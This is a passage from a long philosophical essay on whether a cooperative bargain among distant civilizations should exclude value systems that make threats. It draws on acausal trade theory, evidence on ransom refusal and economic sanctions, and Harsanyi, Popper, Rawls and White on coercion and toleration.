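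Gloor doubts that the participants in a compromise are ever ignorant enough of whether a given commitment would suit their values. Even people who have thought little about it probably have a rough idea. If they commit because they expect to be on the winning side, they cannot infer that less fortunate agents will commit too. He also doubts that people could keep to such a commitment after learning they had lost. The first difficulty may matter less for exclusion than it does in the cake example. The rule needs likely targets and bystanders to adopt it, and potential threateners to expect that they will, but it does not need the consent of those who expect to make threats.

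An updateless agent could also refuse to give in to a threat, because it would respond in the way it would have committed to beforehand. But a threatener could be updateless too, and, as with parties who can read each other's code, updatelessness alone doesn't determine who gives in.

Parties that cannot communicate are also protected because a distant threatener has no leverage over someone who never works out that it exists or what it would demand. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch advises against dwelling on worst-case deals with one imagined civilization. He thinks doing so is a poor way to find good trades, and he has heard of people whose mental health suffered from it.

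### Inferring threats that nobody can see

Someone who makes a threat usually has to find out, or at least predict, whether the target has complied. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds: potential objections*, by Nguyen and Aldred (2024), points out that traders in classic acausal trade usually want to verify that the other side is cooperating, whereas participants in superrational cooperation do not. It adds, tentatively, that commitment races do not seem to make much sense in this setting. A threat between parties that cannot communicate would therefore require much more detailed prediction than superrational cooperation does. The more likely case is a civilization that extorts its own neighbours, but whose values distant strangers might still help promote.

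The strangers cannot see the extortion, so they have to infer it from what they think the civilization values or how they think it makes decisions. Oesterheld describes two ways to estimate the values of distant agents. We could study people on Earth, especially the few who already reason superrationally, or work out which values biological and cultural evolution tend to produce. Both methods might eventually give us a rough idea of which goals are common, but we are unlikely to learn much from them about the constraints that agents accept in pursuing those goals.

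But the definition of a threat-making value system depends on those constraints. In the earlier example, two groups of gardeners had the same goals, but only one was willing to use suffering as leverage. An observer in another galaxy who knew only that both wanted as many gardens as possible could not tell them apart, and would have to exclude both or neither. The sadists who demand nothing would probably do worse, since an observer might reasonably guess that people who enjoy causing suffering would not hesitate to threaten it. In practice, the rule would then exclude value systems for what they value, even though it was meant to exclude them for making threats.

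This matters for deterrence as well as fairness. Suppose a million agents share the same goals, and each could make one threat that would gain $250 on average. Distant strangers are willing to give $400 of help per agent, reduced by the proportion of agents they believe make threats. The strangers can't see whether any single agent refrains, but if one does, this is evidence that others like it do too. Each agent that refrains costs the group an average of $250 in gains from threats but saves it $400 in help, as long as the strangers estimate the proportion accurately.

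If their beliefs reflect only a fraction *t* of any real change in conduct, refraining saves 400*t* and is worthwhile only if *t* is above 62.5 percent. The strength of the correlation within the group makes no difference, because it multiplies the gains from threats and the losses of help equally. When strangers judge by goals alone, *t* is zero. The million agents then lose help because of their goals, whatever they do, so each has as much reason to make threats as before. Exclusion without observation can therefore deter threats only if people very far away can predict whether agents will refrain from making them, not just what goals those agents have.

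Evidence about how agents make decisions might help strangers predict which of them will make threats. If strangers could tell that certain agents reasoned superrationally and were themselves vulnerable to threats, they could expect those agents to show restraint whatever their goals. They would still have to guess about the strongest civilizations, because those have the least to fear from threats.

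Gloor gives a different reason for leaving some value systems out. Learning how best to help three hundred value systems takes longer than learning how to help three, and each new participant reduces the attention the others can expect. He concludes that wider inclusion is not always better, and recommends cooperating mainly with value systems one knows well. Civilizations with unfamiliar values would then presumably do the same among themselves.

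Gloor's argument is about limited attention, not deterrence. He thinks the most inclusive compromise would produce the largest gains if computing power were unlimited. His rule would leave out a harmless but obscure value system and keep a familiar one whose holders made threats. It may still reduce the problem a little, because people can observe the conduct of those they know well.

The compromise might also discourage extortion without excluding anyone. Oesterheld describes research in which psychologists asked people to imagine how various changes would affect society in 2050. The belief that a change would make future people more caring and moral most reliably led them to support it. Oesterheld stresses that this evidence is provisional, but if many distant agents have similar concerns, the compromise utility function will already count extortion as bad wherever it occurs. Participants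 would then avoid giving help that was likely to be used for extortion, but would still build monuments for sadists if this did no harm.

### Norms instead of individual verdicts

Critch suggests that distant civilizations should spend less effort on judging individual trading partners. He argues that trading with one imagined partner at a time is inefficient when a civilization could do what a great many others would approve of. Civilizations also help decide which norms the rest will accept, and he mentions that they might promote a norm through embargoes, by which he means refusing certain kinds of trade. Such an embargo is close to exclusion, but it need not shut out a whole value system.

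He thinks the norms most likely to be widespread are about boundaries, such as cell membranes, garden fences and national borders. Respecting a boundary means getting consent from whoever is on the other side before crossing it. In one of his larger-scale examples, civilizations should get our consent before visiting Earth. A target who gives in to extortion has agreed to do so, so a norm of consent forbids extortion only if agreement under a threat does not count as consent.

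Critch uses a short result in logic, Payor's lemma, to argue that civilizations could settle on a norm without communicating. Suppose the parties will follow a norm if they can prove that a proof of their following it would be enough to make them follow it. The lemma, whose proof takes about six lines, shows that they do follow it. They don't need an endless chain of simulations in which each considers what the others think about what it thinks. The lemma explains how parties already willing to join on those terms could coordinate on excluding threat-makers, but it doesn't give them a reason to be willing.

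In 2026 Critch proposed identifying such norms by imagining that members of every sort of successful civilization are asked whether a behaviour is good or bad, and that all of them try to give the most common answer. He argues that they would call stealing bad, because civilizations that don't have to guard everything against their own members can make longer plans and grow larger, and this argument is simple enough for very different minds to find. He is also fairly confident that they would condemn threatening another civilization with lethal force to take over its resources. He does not claim that they would all follow these norms, because a civilization can recognise a norm and still break it.

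These conclusions support a shared norm against threats better than they support exclusion. Critch uses the same method to argue that mutually beneficial trade is good, and excluding a threat-maker means giving up some of that trade. He also expects widely shared norms to be tolerant, with limits on how strictly anyone enforces them. One critic doubts even the starting point, because a civilization of countless agents under one central superintelligence, which had grown by conquest or by mergers under threat of war, might think taking from others was efficient or never see it as a moral question. If such civilizations are common, the most popular answer is less obvious. Whether a verdict of "bad" could justify exclusion is a separate moral question.

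### Whether the correlations exist

All of this depends on agents with different values making correlated decisions. Oesterheld thinks they do, because agents with almost any goals can use the same decision theory. He also thinks weak correlations are enough in a large universe. If our cooperation makes each of a billion agents 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators.

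DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, is sceptical that humans, early AI systems, and probably even advanced superintelligences should change their behaviour because of evidential cooperation. In his model of decision-making, agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who do not.

Extending Oesterheld's calculation shows why this difference matters so much. Suppose each value system has a great many holders. When one of them decides to help strangers, this is evidence that some strangers will help its values. But it is also evidence that some agents who share its values will stop working for them. If both correlations are equally strong, his condition still holds, and helping is better when *k* × *b*₂ > *b*₁. If the correlation with its own side is *r* times as strong, the condition becomes

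*k* × *b*₂ > *r* × *b*₁.

In the first example, 12 units for strangers were worth more than 10 units for oneself when *r* was 1. With *r* at 2, the strangers would have to gain more than 20 units. A larger universe does not lower this threshold, since it adds agents on both sides.

If *r* is very large, agents have almost no reason to fear that excluding strangers will lead strangers to exclude them, so Oesterheld's main objection to strict membership rules is much weaker. However, they also have almost no reason to help strangers. A threat-maker on the far side of the universe could therefore expect very little from a compromise and would lose very little by being excluded.

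## Evidence from ransom policy and economic sanctions

Nobody has tried excluding threat-makers from a bargain over the long-term future, but governments have long experience with two related policies. Some refuse to pay ransom to terrorists, and many impose economic sanctions, cutting off trade with countries whose conduct they want to punish or change. A government that refuses ransom withholds only what the kidnapper demanded, while one that imposes sanctions also gives up trade that would have benefited both sides. The parties to a bargain would likewise give up mutually beneficial trade if they excluded a threat-maker.

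### When a pledge not to pay fails

The American policy of refusing ransom began with President Nixon's answer to a specific question at a press conference in March 1973. The Palestinian group Black September had taken two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of the man who had killed Senator Robert Kennedy. Nixon said that the United States would not give in to blackmail. Within hours of hearing the news, the terrorists murdered both diplomats and a Belgian official. According to Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Nixon's reply became general policy. Its defenders mostly justify it as a deterrent, since kidnappers who cannot collect a ransom should have no reason to kidnap.

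The economists Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit in advance to not negotiating. In their model, which Sandler and Arce (2003) explain in *Terrorism & game theory*, the government first decides how much to spend on protection, and higher spending makes a kidnapping more likely to fail. The terrorists then consider their chances of capturing a hostage and of winning a concession, and they attack if they expect to gain. The game can end with no attack, a failed attack, a kidnapping that wins a concession, or a kidnapping that does not.

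In a simplified notation, let *f* be the chance that the attack fails and *p* the chance that the government gives in once the terrorists have a hostage. Let *F*, *M* and *N* be what the terrorists get from a failed attack, from a concession, and from a hostage for whom the government concedes nothing. They attack if

*f* × *F* + (1 − *f*) × [*p* × *M* + (1 − *p*) × *N*] > 0.

Suppose that half of all attacks fail, and that terrorists lose 4 when an attack fails, gain 10 from a concession, and lose 2 if they hold a hostage without winning a concession. They attack only if they think the government is more than 50 percent likely to give in, so a believable pledge not to give in stops them. Now suppose that they want publicity, and gain 5 from holding a hostage even without a concession. They then gain 0.5 on average from attacking, even if they are certain that the government won't give in.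 The pledge no longer deters them, and the government has to spend enough on protection to make more than five ninths of attacks fail.

Lapan and Sandler conclude that a pledge never to concede works only if four conditions hold: terrorists believe the pledge, they have nothing to gain except concessions, the government knows beforehand how much it will lose by refusing, and it spends enough to keep terrorists from capturing hostages. Sandler and Arce consider all four doubtful in practice. In a later handbook chapter, *Terrorism* (2007), they identify at least five unstated assumptions behind a policy of never conceding and find that these seldom hold.

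The condition about costs matters most for bargaining over the future. A government makes its pledge without knowing whom the terrorists will capture, and it may prefer to give in if the hostage is important enough. Israel, which also had a policy of not negotiating, was prepared to trade prisoners for schoolchildren whom terrorists seized at Maalot in 1974. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get Americans in Lebanon released. The kidnappers freed some hostages as the arms arrived, but they also took more, which according to Jenkins gave them a "bank account" to trade from. Sandler and Arce think that only something like a constitutional amendment, or a severe punishment for conceding, would stop a government from breaking its pledge. The deep ecologists in Tomasik's example are in the same position, since giving in is better for them than ending the talks.

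### Whether concessions encourage more kidnapping

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) provides the best statistical support for refusing concessions. It compares three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the European Union without Britain, and ten countries with a reputation for paying. (Eight of the ten are EU members, so the last two groups overlap heavily.) It estimates how the underlying rate of kidnappings responded to kidnappers' success in winning concessions. In its model, the number of kidnappings varies randomly around this rate, which can jump at certain dates.

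For 2001 to 2013, they found that these successes encouraged between 64 and 87 percent more kidnappings, depending on the group. The 87 percent figure is for the United States and Britain, and Brandt and his co-authors think the two countries avoided that increase by mostly refusing. For 1978 to 2013, the range was 26 to 57 percent. Jenkins reports that the median rate rose by 80 percent for the EU group after 2006 and by 72 percent for the ten reputed payers after 2008.

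Between 2001 and 2013, kidnappers obtained concessions in 10.7 percent of cases with American hostages and 10.4 percent of cases with British ones, compared with 21.1 percent for the EU group and 23.8 percent for the ten. Some of the concessions for Americans may have come from other governments. The study therefore compares lower and higher rates of concession, and does not show what would happen if a country never conceded.

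Jenkins is more sceptical that refusal deters kidnappers. When he and his colleagues at RAND studied hostage cases in the 1970s, they found little correlation between a government's policy and whether kidnappings continued. The Global Terrorism Database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans from 1970 to 2016, about eight a year, with no clear pattern over time. Americans are kidnapped more than any other nationality, and Britons come second, although the US and UK governments refuse most firmly to pay.

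Other researchers agree that terrorists do not seem to choose victims based on their governments' ransom policies. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens terrorists took hostage. It attributes kidnappings mainly to general instability in countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen. Jenkins discusses a 2015 study for West Point in which Loertscher and Milton found no discernible increase in kidnappings of French citizens, although the press often accuses France of paying ransoms.

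However, counts by nationality are weak evidence against Brandt and his co-authors. Americans and Britons travel and work in many dangerous places, so they might head the list even if their governments' refusal to pay ransoms protected them. The counts don't show how many more of them terrorists would have kidnapped if those governments had paid. Brandt and his co-authors try to estimate this, but they cannot easily rule out other causes. Jenkins points out that after 2001 al-Qaeda kidnapped many people in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier targets than Americans or Britons. If groups there were growing stronger anyway, both kidnappings and ransoms would have risen without one causing the other.

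Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusal deters it, though he admits to being on "soft ground". The two claims differ because a policy can prevent an increase without producing a decline. In Brazil, concessions were followed by more kidnappings. The government released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador, whom guerrillas kidnapped in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, both kidnapped in 1970. Uruguay refused to negotiate, but kidnappings continued there too, often for publicity.

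Newer research is inconclusive. Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* summarises a study of two jihadist groups in West Africa between 2017 and 2023, which compared how their attacks changed after ransom payments with how they changed when nobody had paid. Payments led to more or worse attacks in some cases but not in others. The study measured attacks in general, so it is more relevant to what terrorists do with the money than to whether they kidnap again.

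### Why refusal often fails to deter, and what it costs

Jenkins suggests that a policy of refusal might not deter kidnappers because they may not know about it, believe it, or care. Ignorance probably explains few cases, since remote tribal groups and individuals, some of them mentally ill, carried out only 18 of the 356 kidnappings. Disbelief is easier to understand, because the American government has never stopped families and companies from paying, and other governments have made concessions to free Americans. A review of 20 countries summarised by Insight Threat Intelligence found large differences between what states say about ransom and what they do.

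Jenkins considers indifference the most important reason. Unknown kidnappers took 118 of the 356 Americans, and most of these cases appear to be the work of criminal gangs, who do not care whether a government or a family pays. Political groups may want publicity, a shield against bombing, or an excuse for murder. *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?* similarly cites the vast number of kidnappings without any demand. In Lapan and Sandler's terms, *N* is positive for these groups.

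Refusal can also redirect threats towards people who will pay. In the 1970s the Argentine government took a hard line, so guerrillas turned to kidnapping company executives. Their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Uruguay's guerrillas needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, while a single kidnapping in Argentina could raise that much. Other kinds of protection also redirect threats. Sandler and Arce report that when airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, terrorists immediately switched from hijacking planes to kidnapping.

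The evidence is mixed on whether banning everyone from paying would solve this. Jenkins finds little apparent effect in Italy and Colombia. Recorded Future's *What is Old is New Again*, by contrast, cites research by Barbieri and Mete suggesting that Italy's ban led criminal groups to kidnap less, although drug dealing had also become a more convenient business. Families kept paying in secret, and the government could not tell how often. In Nigeria, an attempt to criminalise ransom failed in 2022, and ISS Africa reports that families increasingly raise ransoms through social media. RUSI's *Closing the Gap* concludes that states are not ready to commit to enforcing an international ban.

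Refusing to pay ransom harms the hostages. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47 percent of their American hostages and 12 percent of their other Western hostages. New America reports that al-Qaeda and its affiliates freed more than three quarters of the 130 Westerners they kidnapped, but only two of eight Americans.

Combining these figures with the estimate by Brandt and his co-authors suggests that paying ransoms could increase kidnappings and still reduce the number of hostages killed, though neither study draws this conclusion. Suppose that jihadists kidnap 100 people from a country that refuses to pay and kill 47 of them. If paying led to 87 percent more kidnappings but lowered the share killed to 12 percent, they would kidnap 187 people and kill about 22. Kidnappings would have to almost quadruple before paying led to more deaths than refusing.

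This calculation is too favourable to paying. Jihadists are especially hostile to the United States, so they might kill many American hostages even if Washington paid. Ransoms also buy weapons, which kill people who were never hostages. But the calculation shows why counting threats is not enough to judge a policy. Someone trying to prevent astronomical suffering would care mainly about how many threats people carry out. A policy that halved the number of threats could still make matters worse if it more than doubled the chance that each one was carried out.

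Even when refusal deters nobody, it keeps resources away from people who make threats. Jenkins notes that American officials have increasingly justified the policy this way. The same benefit would apply to bargains about the future.

According to Jenkins, what happens to kidnappers seems to affect kidnapping more than anyone's policy on ransom does. Families in the United States have routinely paid ransoms, yet kidnapping for ransom is uncommon there because the police usually catch the kidnappers and courts punish them severely. In Latin America and Europe, kidnappings declined after governments destroyed the groups responsible, sometimes with great brutality that extended to other people. This supports the idea behind exclusion, that threateners should face a penalty beyond not being paid. But these kidnappers lost their freedom or their lives, a much heavier penalty than losing trade,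 and most terrorists had no trade with their targets to lose.

### Sanctions and the threat of lost trade

Countries do have trade to lose, so sanctions are a closer analogue of exclusion. The best-known estimate of how often sanctions work comes from Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg's *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), which covers cases since the First World War. It scores each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country achieved its aim, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. A case counts as a success if the product of the two scores is at least 9. About a third of all cases meet this threshold, as do roughly half of those where the aim was a modest change of policy.

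Robert Pape objected in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) that an earlier edition had credited sanctions with results that had other causes. He re-examined the 40 successes it reported among 115 cases and accepted only five, which put the success rate at about 4 percent. He argued that military force had decided 18 of the other 35. Elliott replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions could succeed alone, whereas she and her colleagues had asked whether they helped. Pape's question is more relevant to exclusion only if the parties have no other means of pressure.

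Both estimates also leave out most cases where the threat of sanctions was enough, so they cannot show how well threats work. Suppose that governments threaten 100 countries with sanctions. Sixty give way at once, and governments impose sanctions on the other 40, of which ten later give way. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions finds a success rate of 25 percent, although 70 of the 100 countries complied. If instead none gives way at once and 25 do so after sanctions begin, the researcher finds the same rate.

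Daniel Drezner, in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), tested whether this happens in practice by including cases in which American pressure ended before any sanctions began. He found that many cases ended at that stage, and that they brought larger concessions than those in which the United States imposed sanctions. Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou reached a compatible conclusion from a game-theoretic model in *A Theory of Economic Sanctions and Issue Linkage* (2004). Sanctions that would succeed tend to do so when they are threatened, so the sanctions that are imposed fall on the most stubborn targets and probably won't change their behaviour. A country may still have to impose them, since targets would otherwise have little reason to believe its threats.

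This helps the case for exclusion, but less than it might seem to, because a long list of failed sanctions is compatible both with a policy that deters almost everyone and with one that deters nobody. Drezner's evidence favours the more hopeful reading for the disputes he studied, but governments choose their disputes and may avoid threatening countries they expect to hold out.

Even a complete record of threatened sanctions would omit countries that behaved well from the start because they feared losing trade. These cases matter most for exclusion, which is meant to stop people from making threats at all. Sanctions usually try to make a government reverse something it has already done, which is probably harder than deterring it, because the government would have to back down in public. The success rates of sanctions may therefore understate how well a known rule of exclusion would deter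 threats.

### From kidnappers and states to value systems

Ransom policy shows most clearly that rewarding threats tends to encourage them. This should also be true of any party that responds to what it expects to gain. How strongly it would respond is much harder to predict, because kidnappers can learn from a long series of earlier cases, while groups that settle the future in a single bargain would have no such record. The Brazilian guerrillas, for example, asked for more prisoners after seeing the government release the first 15. Groups bargaining only once would have to predict each other's behavior from their commitments and character.

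Better information might make refusal and exclusion more effective. Kidnappers have often had good reason to doubt that the United States would stick to its ransom policy. Parties who could inspect each other's binding contracts would have less reason for doubt, and they would all know the rules. But refusal would still not work against threateners who benefit from carrying out the threat, such as kidnappers who want publicity.

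The higher stakes, however, suggest that refusing to give in would be harder and riskier here. In Lapan and Sandler's model, a government breaks its pledge not to give in when terrorists capture someone valuable enough. To people who abhor suffering, a threat to fill galaxies with it would be worse than the capture of any hostage. Governments have given in to save a handful of people, so we should expect the temptation to be far greater in this case. A country that faces several kidnappings a year can accept some terrible outcomes if its policy saves lives on average. In a single bargain, one executed threat might destroy most of the value at stake, and no later bargain would make up for it.

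The parties may also be more equal in power. Police deter kidnappers because the state is much stronger than a gang and can usually destroy one if it is determined to. Groups that each control many galaxies would be more like states, which keep their territory and armies under sanctions. States have also found it hard to act together against terrorists. Sandler and Arce describe host governments that undermine other countries' efforts by letting a terrorist group operate freely as long as its attacks don't harm them. They also report that United Nations conventions against hijacking and attacks on diplomats had no measurable effect, which they blame on each country waiting for others to enforce the conventions.

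A government can offer to lift sanctions, so a country under them still has something to gain by changing its policies. Permanent exclusion offers no such incentive, so the evidence that sanctions sometimes work after they begin does not apply to it.

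## Whether exclusion can be justified without judging the values abhorrent

A government can refuse to pay kidnappers without taking any view of their cause. It only has to believe that paying would lead to more kidnappings. The parties to a bargain over the future could likewise exclude threat-makers on the instrumental ground that exclusion makes extortion unprofitable. They could also exclude a group on the moral ground that its goals are too terrible to deserve a share.

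### Reasons for keeping the grounds apart

Nobody appears to have published a full case for relying on the instrumental ground alone, but most of such a case follows from the argument about deterrence.

Tomasik's deep ecologists might be horrified to see wild nature dismantled, and his animal welfarists might be horrified to see it spread across the galaxy, along with the suffering it contains. If each group could exclude any values it found abhorrent, they would exclude each other and there would be no bargain. But both could agree, without changing their views about wild animals, that nobody should create suffering or destroy a species just to extract concessions from the other side.

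The parties also need less confidence in their own morality to exclude groups for making threats than to exclude them for their values. Suppose a welfarist is 90 percent sure that the ecologists are wrong. If she excludes them for their values, she accepts a 10 percent chance of shutting the better view out of the future. She doesn't have to know which view is better to exclude only groups that make threats. She may be wrong about whether exclusion deters threats, but she can look for evidence.

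Under such a rule, a group that made threats would be excluded even if its goals were admirable. The welfarists would lose their share if they threatened to wipe out a species unless the ecologists gave them territory for an animal sanctuary, while the hypothetical sadists who use 5 of their own galaxies for suffering and demand nothing would keep theirs. A group that could prove it had given up making threats would have a strong case for being readmitted.

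It is less clear that everyone could accept the rule. Political philosophers who believe in "public reason" hold that the state may coerce people only for reasons accessible to all citizens. As *Justification, Coercion, and the Place of Public Reason* explains, this view faces the objection that it can't justify using coercion to protect basic rights from deeply illiberal people. Threat-makers might similarly reject a rule against threats. Most of them have some reason to want one, because others could threaten them too. The gardeners who threaten their neighbours, for example, also have gardens. They would prefer a rule that exempts them. But a group too strong for anyone to threaten may have no reason to accept the rule. The others can reply that they don't need the group's consent to stop trading with it, but this reply works only if they don't owe the group a share.

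### Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences

The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known version of the moral ground in "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour" (1977; reprinted in Sen and Williams, *Utilitarianism and beyond*, 1982). Harsanyi was a utilitarian who thought society should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, counting what they would want if they were well informed and thinking clearly. But he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, however well informed. He argued that utilitarian concern for other people rests on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice. He still counted the malicious person as a member of the moral community and excluded only his malicious preferences.

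Harsanyi therefore excludes preferences rather than people. Suppose the sadists' utility is *m* + *s*, where *m* comes from monuments and *s* from suffering. A compromise that gives them weight *λ* would normally include *λ*(*m* + *s*). Harsanyi would include only *λm*, while excluding the sadists entirely would remove both terms.

His rule therefore weakens deterrence less than refusing all trade with sadists would. Suppose trade is again worth $400 to the sadists, but 5 percent of that value comes from trades concerning suffering, which the others refuse from the start. The sadists still have $380 to lose, so the minimum chance of payment that makes a threat worthwhile falls only from 60 to about 59 percent. If the others refused all trade, it would fall to one third.

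Many people will find Harsanyi's exclusion obviously right. Law, in *Evil pleasure*, discusses why it seems odious to count a sadist's pleasure even when the victim's pain easily outweighs it. Adding more attackers adds more pleasure to weigh against that pain, yet the crime seems worse. Law notes that this difficulty would largely disappear if sadistic satisfaction did not contribute to wellbeing. But a sadist could dispute that claim about wellbeing as easily as a claim about right and wrong.

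In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1999) raises a different objection to Harsanyi's reliance on preferences. He argues that Harsanyi's reasons for counting informed preferences rather than actual ones should have led him to count happiness instead. If Ann wants Ben to be happy, counting both her preference and his happiness counts his happiness twice. Ng would therefore leave out Ann's pure concern for Ben but include any happiness she gets from helping him.

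The same reasoning would exclude pure malice without anyone having to judge it evil. But it would presumably still count the pleasure that sadists get from others' suffering, which troubles people most. It would also ruin moral trade. In Ord's example, Victoria cares about animals and Paul cares about the poor, and neither is trying to become happier. If their concern for others did not count, they would have nothing to trade.

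Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences is therefore hard to derive from a neutral accounting rule. He held that a person's own preferences are the final measure of what is good for that person, so excluding some of them needs a further premise about goodwill. He returned to the subject in *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988). Most of us may accept the premise, but it will not settle disputes about which preferences are antisocial. An animal welfarist, for example, might count a love of predators as antisocial. And the gardeners who threaten to create suffering have no antisocial preferences for Harsanyi to exclude, because they want only gardens.

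### Popper and Rawls on tolerating the intolerant

Philosophers have examined in more detail the similar problem of whether a tolerant society must tolerate people who would destroy tolerance. Karl Popper raised it in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), and Mounk writes in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant* that Popper barely returned to it. Popper argued that unlimited tolerance would cause tolerance to disappear. He claimed the right to suppress intolerant philosophies, by force if necessary, when their followers answered arguments with "fists or pistols", but he did not want to suppress them in every case.

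Victoria University of Wellington's *What Karl Popper can teach modern New Zealanders* (2019) takes this to mean that people should be open to all sorts of ideas but not tolerate attempts to shut down debate by force. Mounk also denies that Popper advocated censorship. On this reading, Popper's limit depends on conduct, like a rule against threats. However, in the passage quoted in Goodreads' *The Open Society and Its Enemies Quotes*, Popper goes on to claim that any movement preaching intolerance places itself outside the law, and he compares incitement to intolerance with incitement to murder. Preaching is conduct too, but we can identify the preaching of intolerance only by its message. A similar rule for the bargain would exclude people who taught that extortion was acceptable, even if they had never threatened anyone.

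In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1971) asks what principles people would choose in an "original position", where they do not know their own place in society or their own moral and religious beliefs. He thinks they would choose equal liberty of conscience, and then asks how citizens should treat a sect that rejects it.

He first thinks the sect could not complain if others denied it equal liberty, because people can complain only about violations of principles they accept themselves. The sect might reply that it does follow a general principle, that everyone must obey God. Rawls answers that even if everyone should obey God, this would not give anyone the authority to decide for others what God requires.

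But Rawls denies that this gives others a right to suppress the sect. Mandle and Reidy (2015), in *Toleration*, call that inference the fallacy he wanted to expose. Other citizens may object to an injustice even if its victim cannot. Rawls would restrict the intolerant only when the tolerant "sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. Otherwise he would leave the sect alone, partly because he expects people who benefit from a just constitution to become loyal to it. He admits that this may not work if the sect starts out very strong or grows very fast, and says philosophy alone cannot resolve that case.

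Rawls's argument supports a narrower rule for the bargain than excluding every value system that makes threats. A group that has threatened others can hardly complain when those others put pressure on it, but that does not justify excluding it. A group that would make threats but has no means of harming anyone should keep its share. However, Rawls was writing about basic liberties, and losing a chance to trade is a smaller loss than losing freedom of conscience. The parties might therefore reasonably stop trading with a group that poses less danger than would justify restricting its liberties. They may also have less time to wait for loyalty to grow, since a group that gets its share in a single bargain might already be strong enough to impose its will.

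Rawls also explains why the reason for a restriction matters even when the restriction is the same. Locke and Rousseau would have denied toleration to some groups because they thought those groups endangered public order. Aquinas defended the death penalty for heretics because he thought corrupting the faith was worse than counterfeiting money. Rawls thinks more experience would probably have shown Locke and Rousseau their mistake, but that no experience could have refuted Aquinas's reason, because it was a matter of faith.

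The instrumental ground has the same advantage, because the parties have a reason to stop excluding groups that turn out to make no more threats than anyone else. But people can keep making a mistaken argument about consequences for a long time if it suits them. Locke, for example, thought Catholics and atheists could not be relied on to keep the bonds of civil society, and many of his countrymen already distrusted both groups.

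### Defining threats without a shared morality

Even a rule that ignores goals may depend on morality when the parties decide what counts as a threat. Two examples in Stephen White's *On the Moral Objection to Coercion* (2017) suggest that it does. A supervisor who wants an employee to finish his reports may threaten to fire him but not to slash his tyres, even if he would much rather lose his tyres than his job. Similarly, a private investigator may refuse to look for stolen jewels unless the owner pays $1,000, but a police detective may not, because the detective already has a duty to investigate.

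White's explanation is that such threats shift responsibility. A mugger is responsible for not shooting anyone. By saying "your money or your life", she tries to get her victim's money by making it his job to prevent the shooting. She remains responsible too, but he now has to consider her possible crime when deciding what to do with his wallet. White thinks this wrongs him even if she never fires.

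If we need to know what people are morally allowed to do before we can tell which threats are wrong, parties with different moralities will often disagree about them. The sadists think they are allowed to fill their own galaxies with suffering, but their neighbours disagree. If the sadists offered to stop in return for 3 galaxies, they might see the offer as a legitimate trade, while their neighbours might see it as a wrongful threat.

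White also discusses threats to do something permissible, which bring his account closer to a factual one. In one case, a man threatens to burn the only copy of his book unless someone goes on a date with him. He has every right to burn it, but doing so would be foolish, and his threat makes the other person responsible for protecting him from his own folly. The threatening gardeners do much the same when they offer to ruin 2 galaxies of their own gardens. We can see that this would be a bad decision by their own standards without deciding whether the suffering would be wrong.

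This is close to Elhauge's test for contrived threats. The sadists threaten to fill 20 galaxies with suffering, but filling 15 of them would be foolish by the sadists' own standards, so White and Elhauge would both object to that part of the threat. Elhauge would call the part about the other 5 a warning, while White would call it a wrongful threat if filling those galaxies was wrong. Parties who cannot agree about sincere goals, such as filling those 5, could still write a rule that covered the threat to fill the 15.

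The comparison has limits, because a customer who threatens to walk away from a car he badly wants may also be threatening to act foolishly, and White thinks such a customer does nothing wrong. The rule does not cover him, since it applies only to threats to create something the target considers bad.

Garnett, in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, argues that the word "coercion" covers two overlapping concepts, one of a type of moral wrong and the other of a type of moral bad. A rule with an instrumental purpose requires neither concept. It only has to identify behaviour that people will stop if they no longer gain from it, and a factual test can do that. The parties do have to agree to use that test, which is not neutral in its effects because sadists do better under it than they would under a moral baseline. But people can agree on a procedure for different reasons, as members of rival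 religions can agree on a property law that suits none of them perfectly.

Another problem is that a rule excluding threat-making value systems would not apply to someone who only ever bluffed. Suppose Gray says she will break Black's finger unless he gives her some information, and he believes her. White thinks Black has the same complaint whether or not she is bluffing. A rule based on conduct would apply to Gray in either case, and nobody would have to find out what she was really willing to do.

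### Is exclusion itself a threat?

Whether "behave or lose your share" is a threat depends on whether people already have a claim to their shares. In Tomasik's example, exclusion would take the weaker welfarists from about 34 back to 20.

Suppose first that everyone is entitled to a fair share, and that 34 is the welfarists' share. The ecologists are then saying they will make the welfarists 14 worse off than the baseline if the welfarists make threats, which is itself a threat in this report's sense. But it is more like a law against burglary than like extortion, because the welfarists can keep all 34 by not making threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people commonly think states may use coercion to prevent private violence and coercion.

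But that comparison brings in moral premises. White's view implies that the ecologists may threaten to take the 14 only if they may really take it. If the welfarists are entitled to it, the ecologists need to show that making a threat forfeits the entitlement. Showing that taking the 14 would deter others is not enough, because excluding a threatener's innocent friends might deter even better, and they have forfeited nothing. A principle of forfeiture would also limit the penalty, since someone who threatened to ruin one galaxy would not obviously forfeit a hundred. And because there may be no state above both sides, the ecologists would have to defend their right to impose the penalty. These are all moral judgements about conduct, and the ecologists can make them without judging the welfarists' goals.

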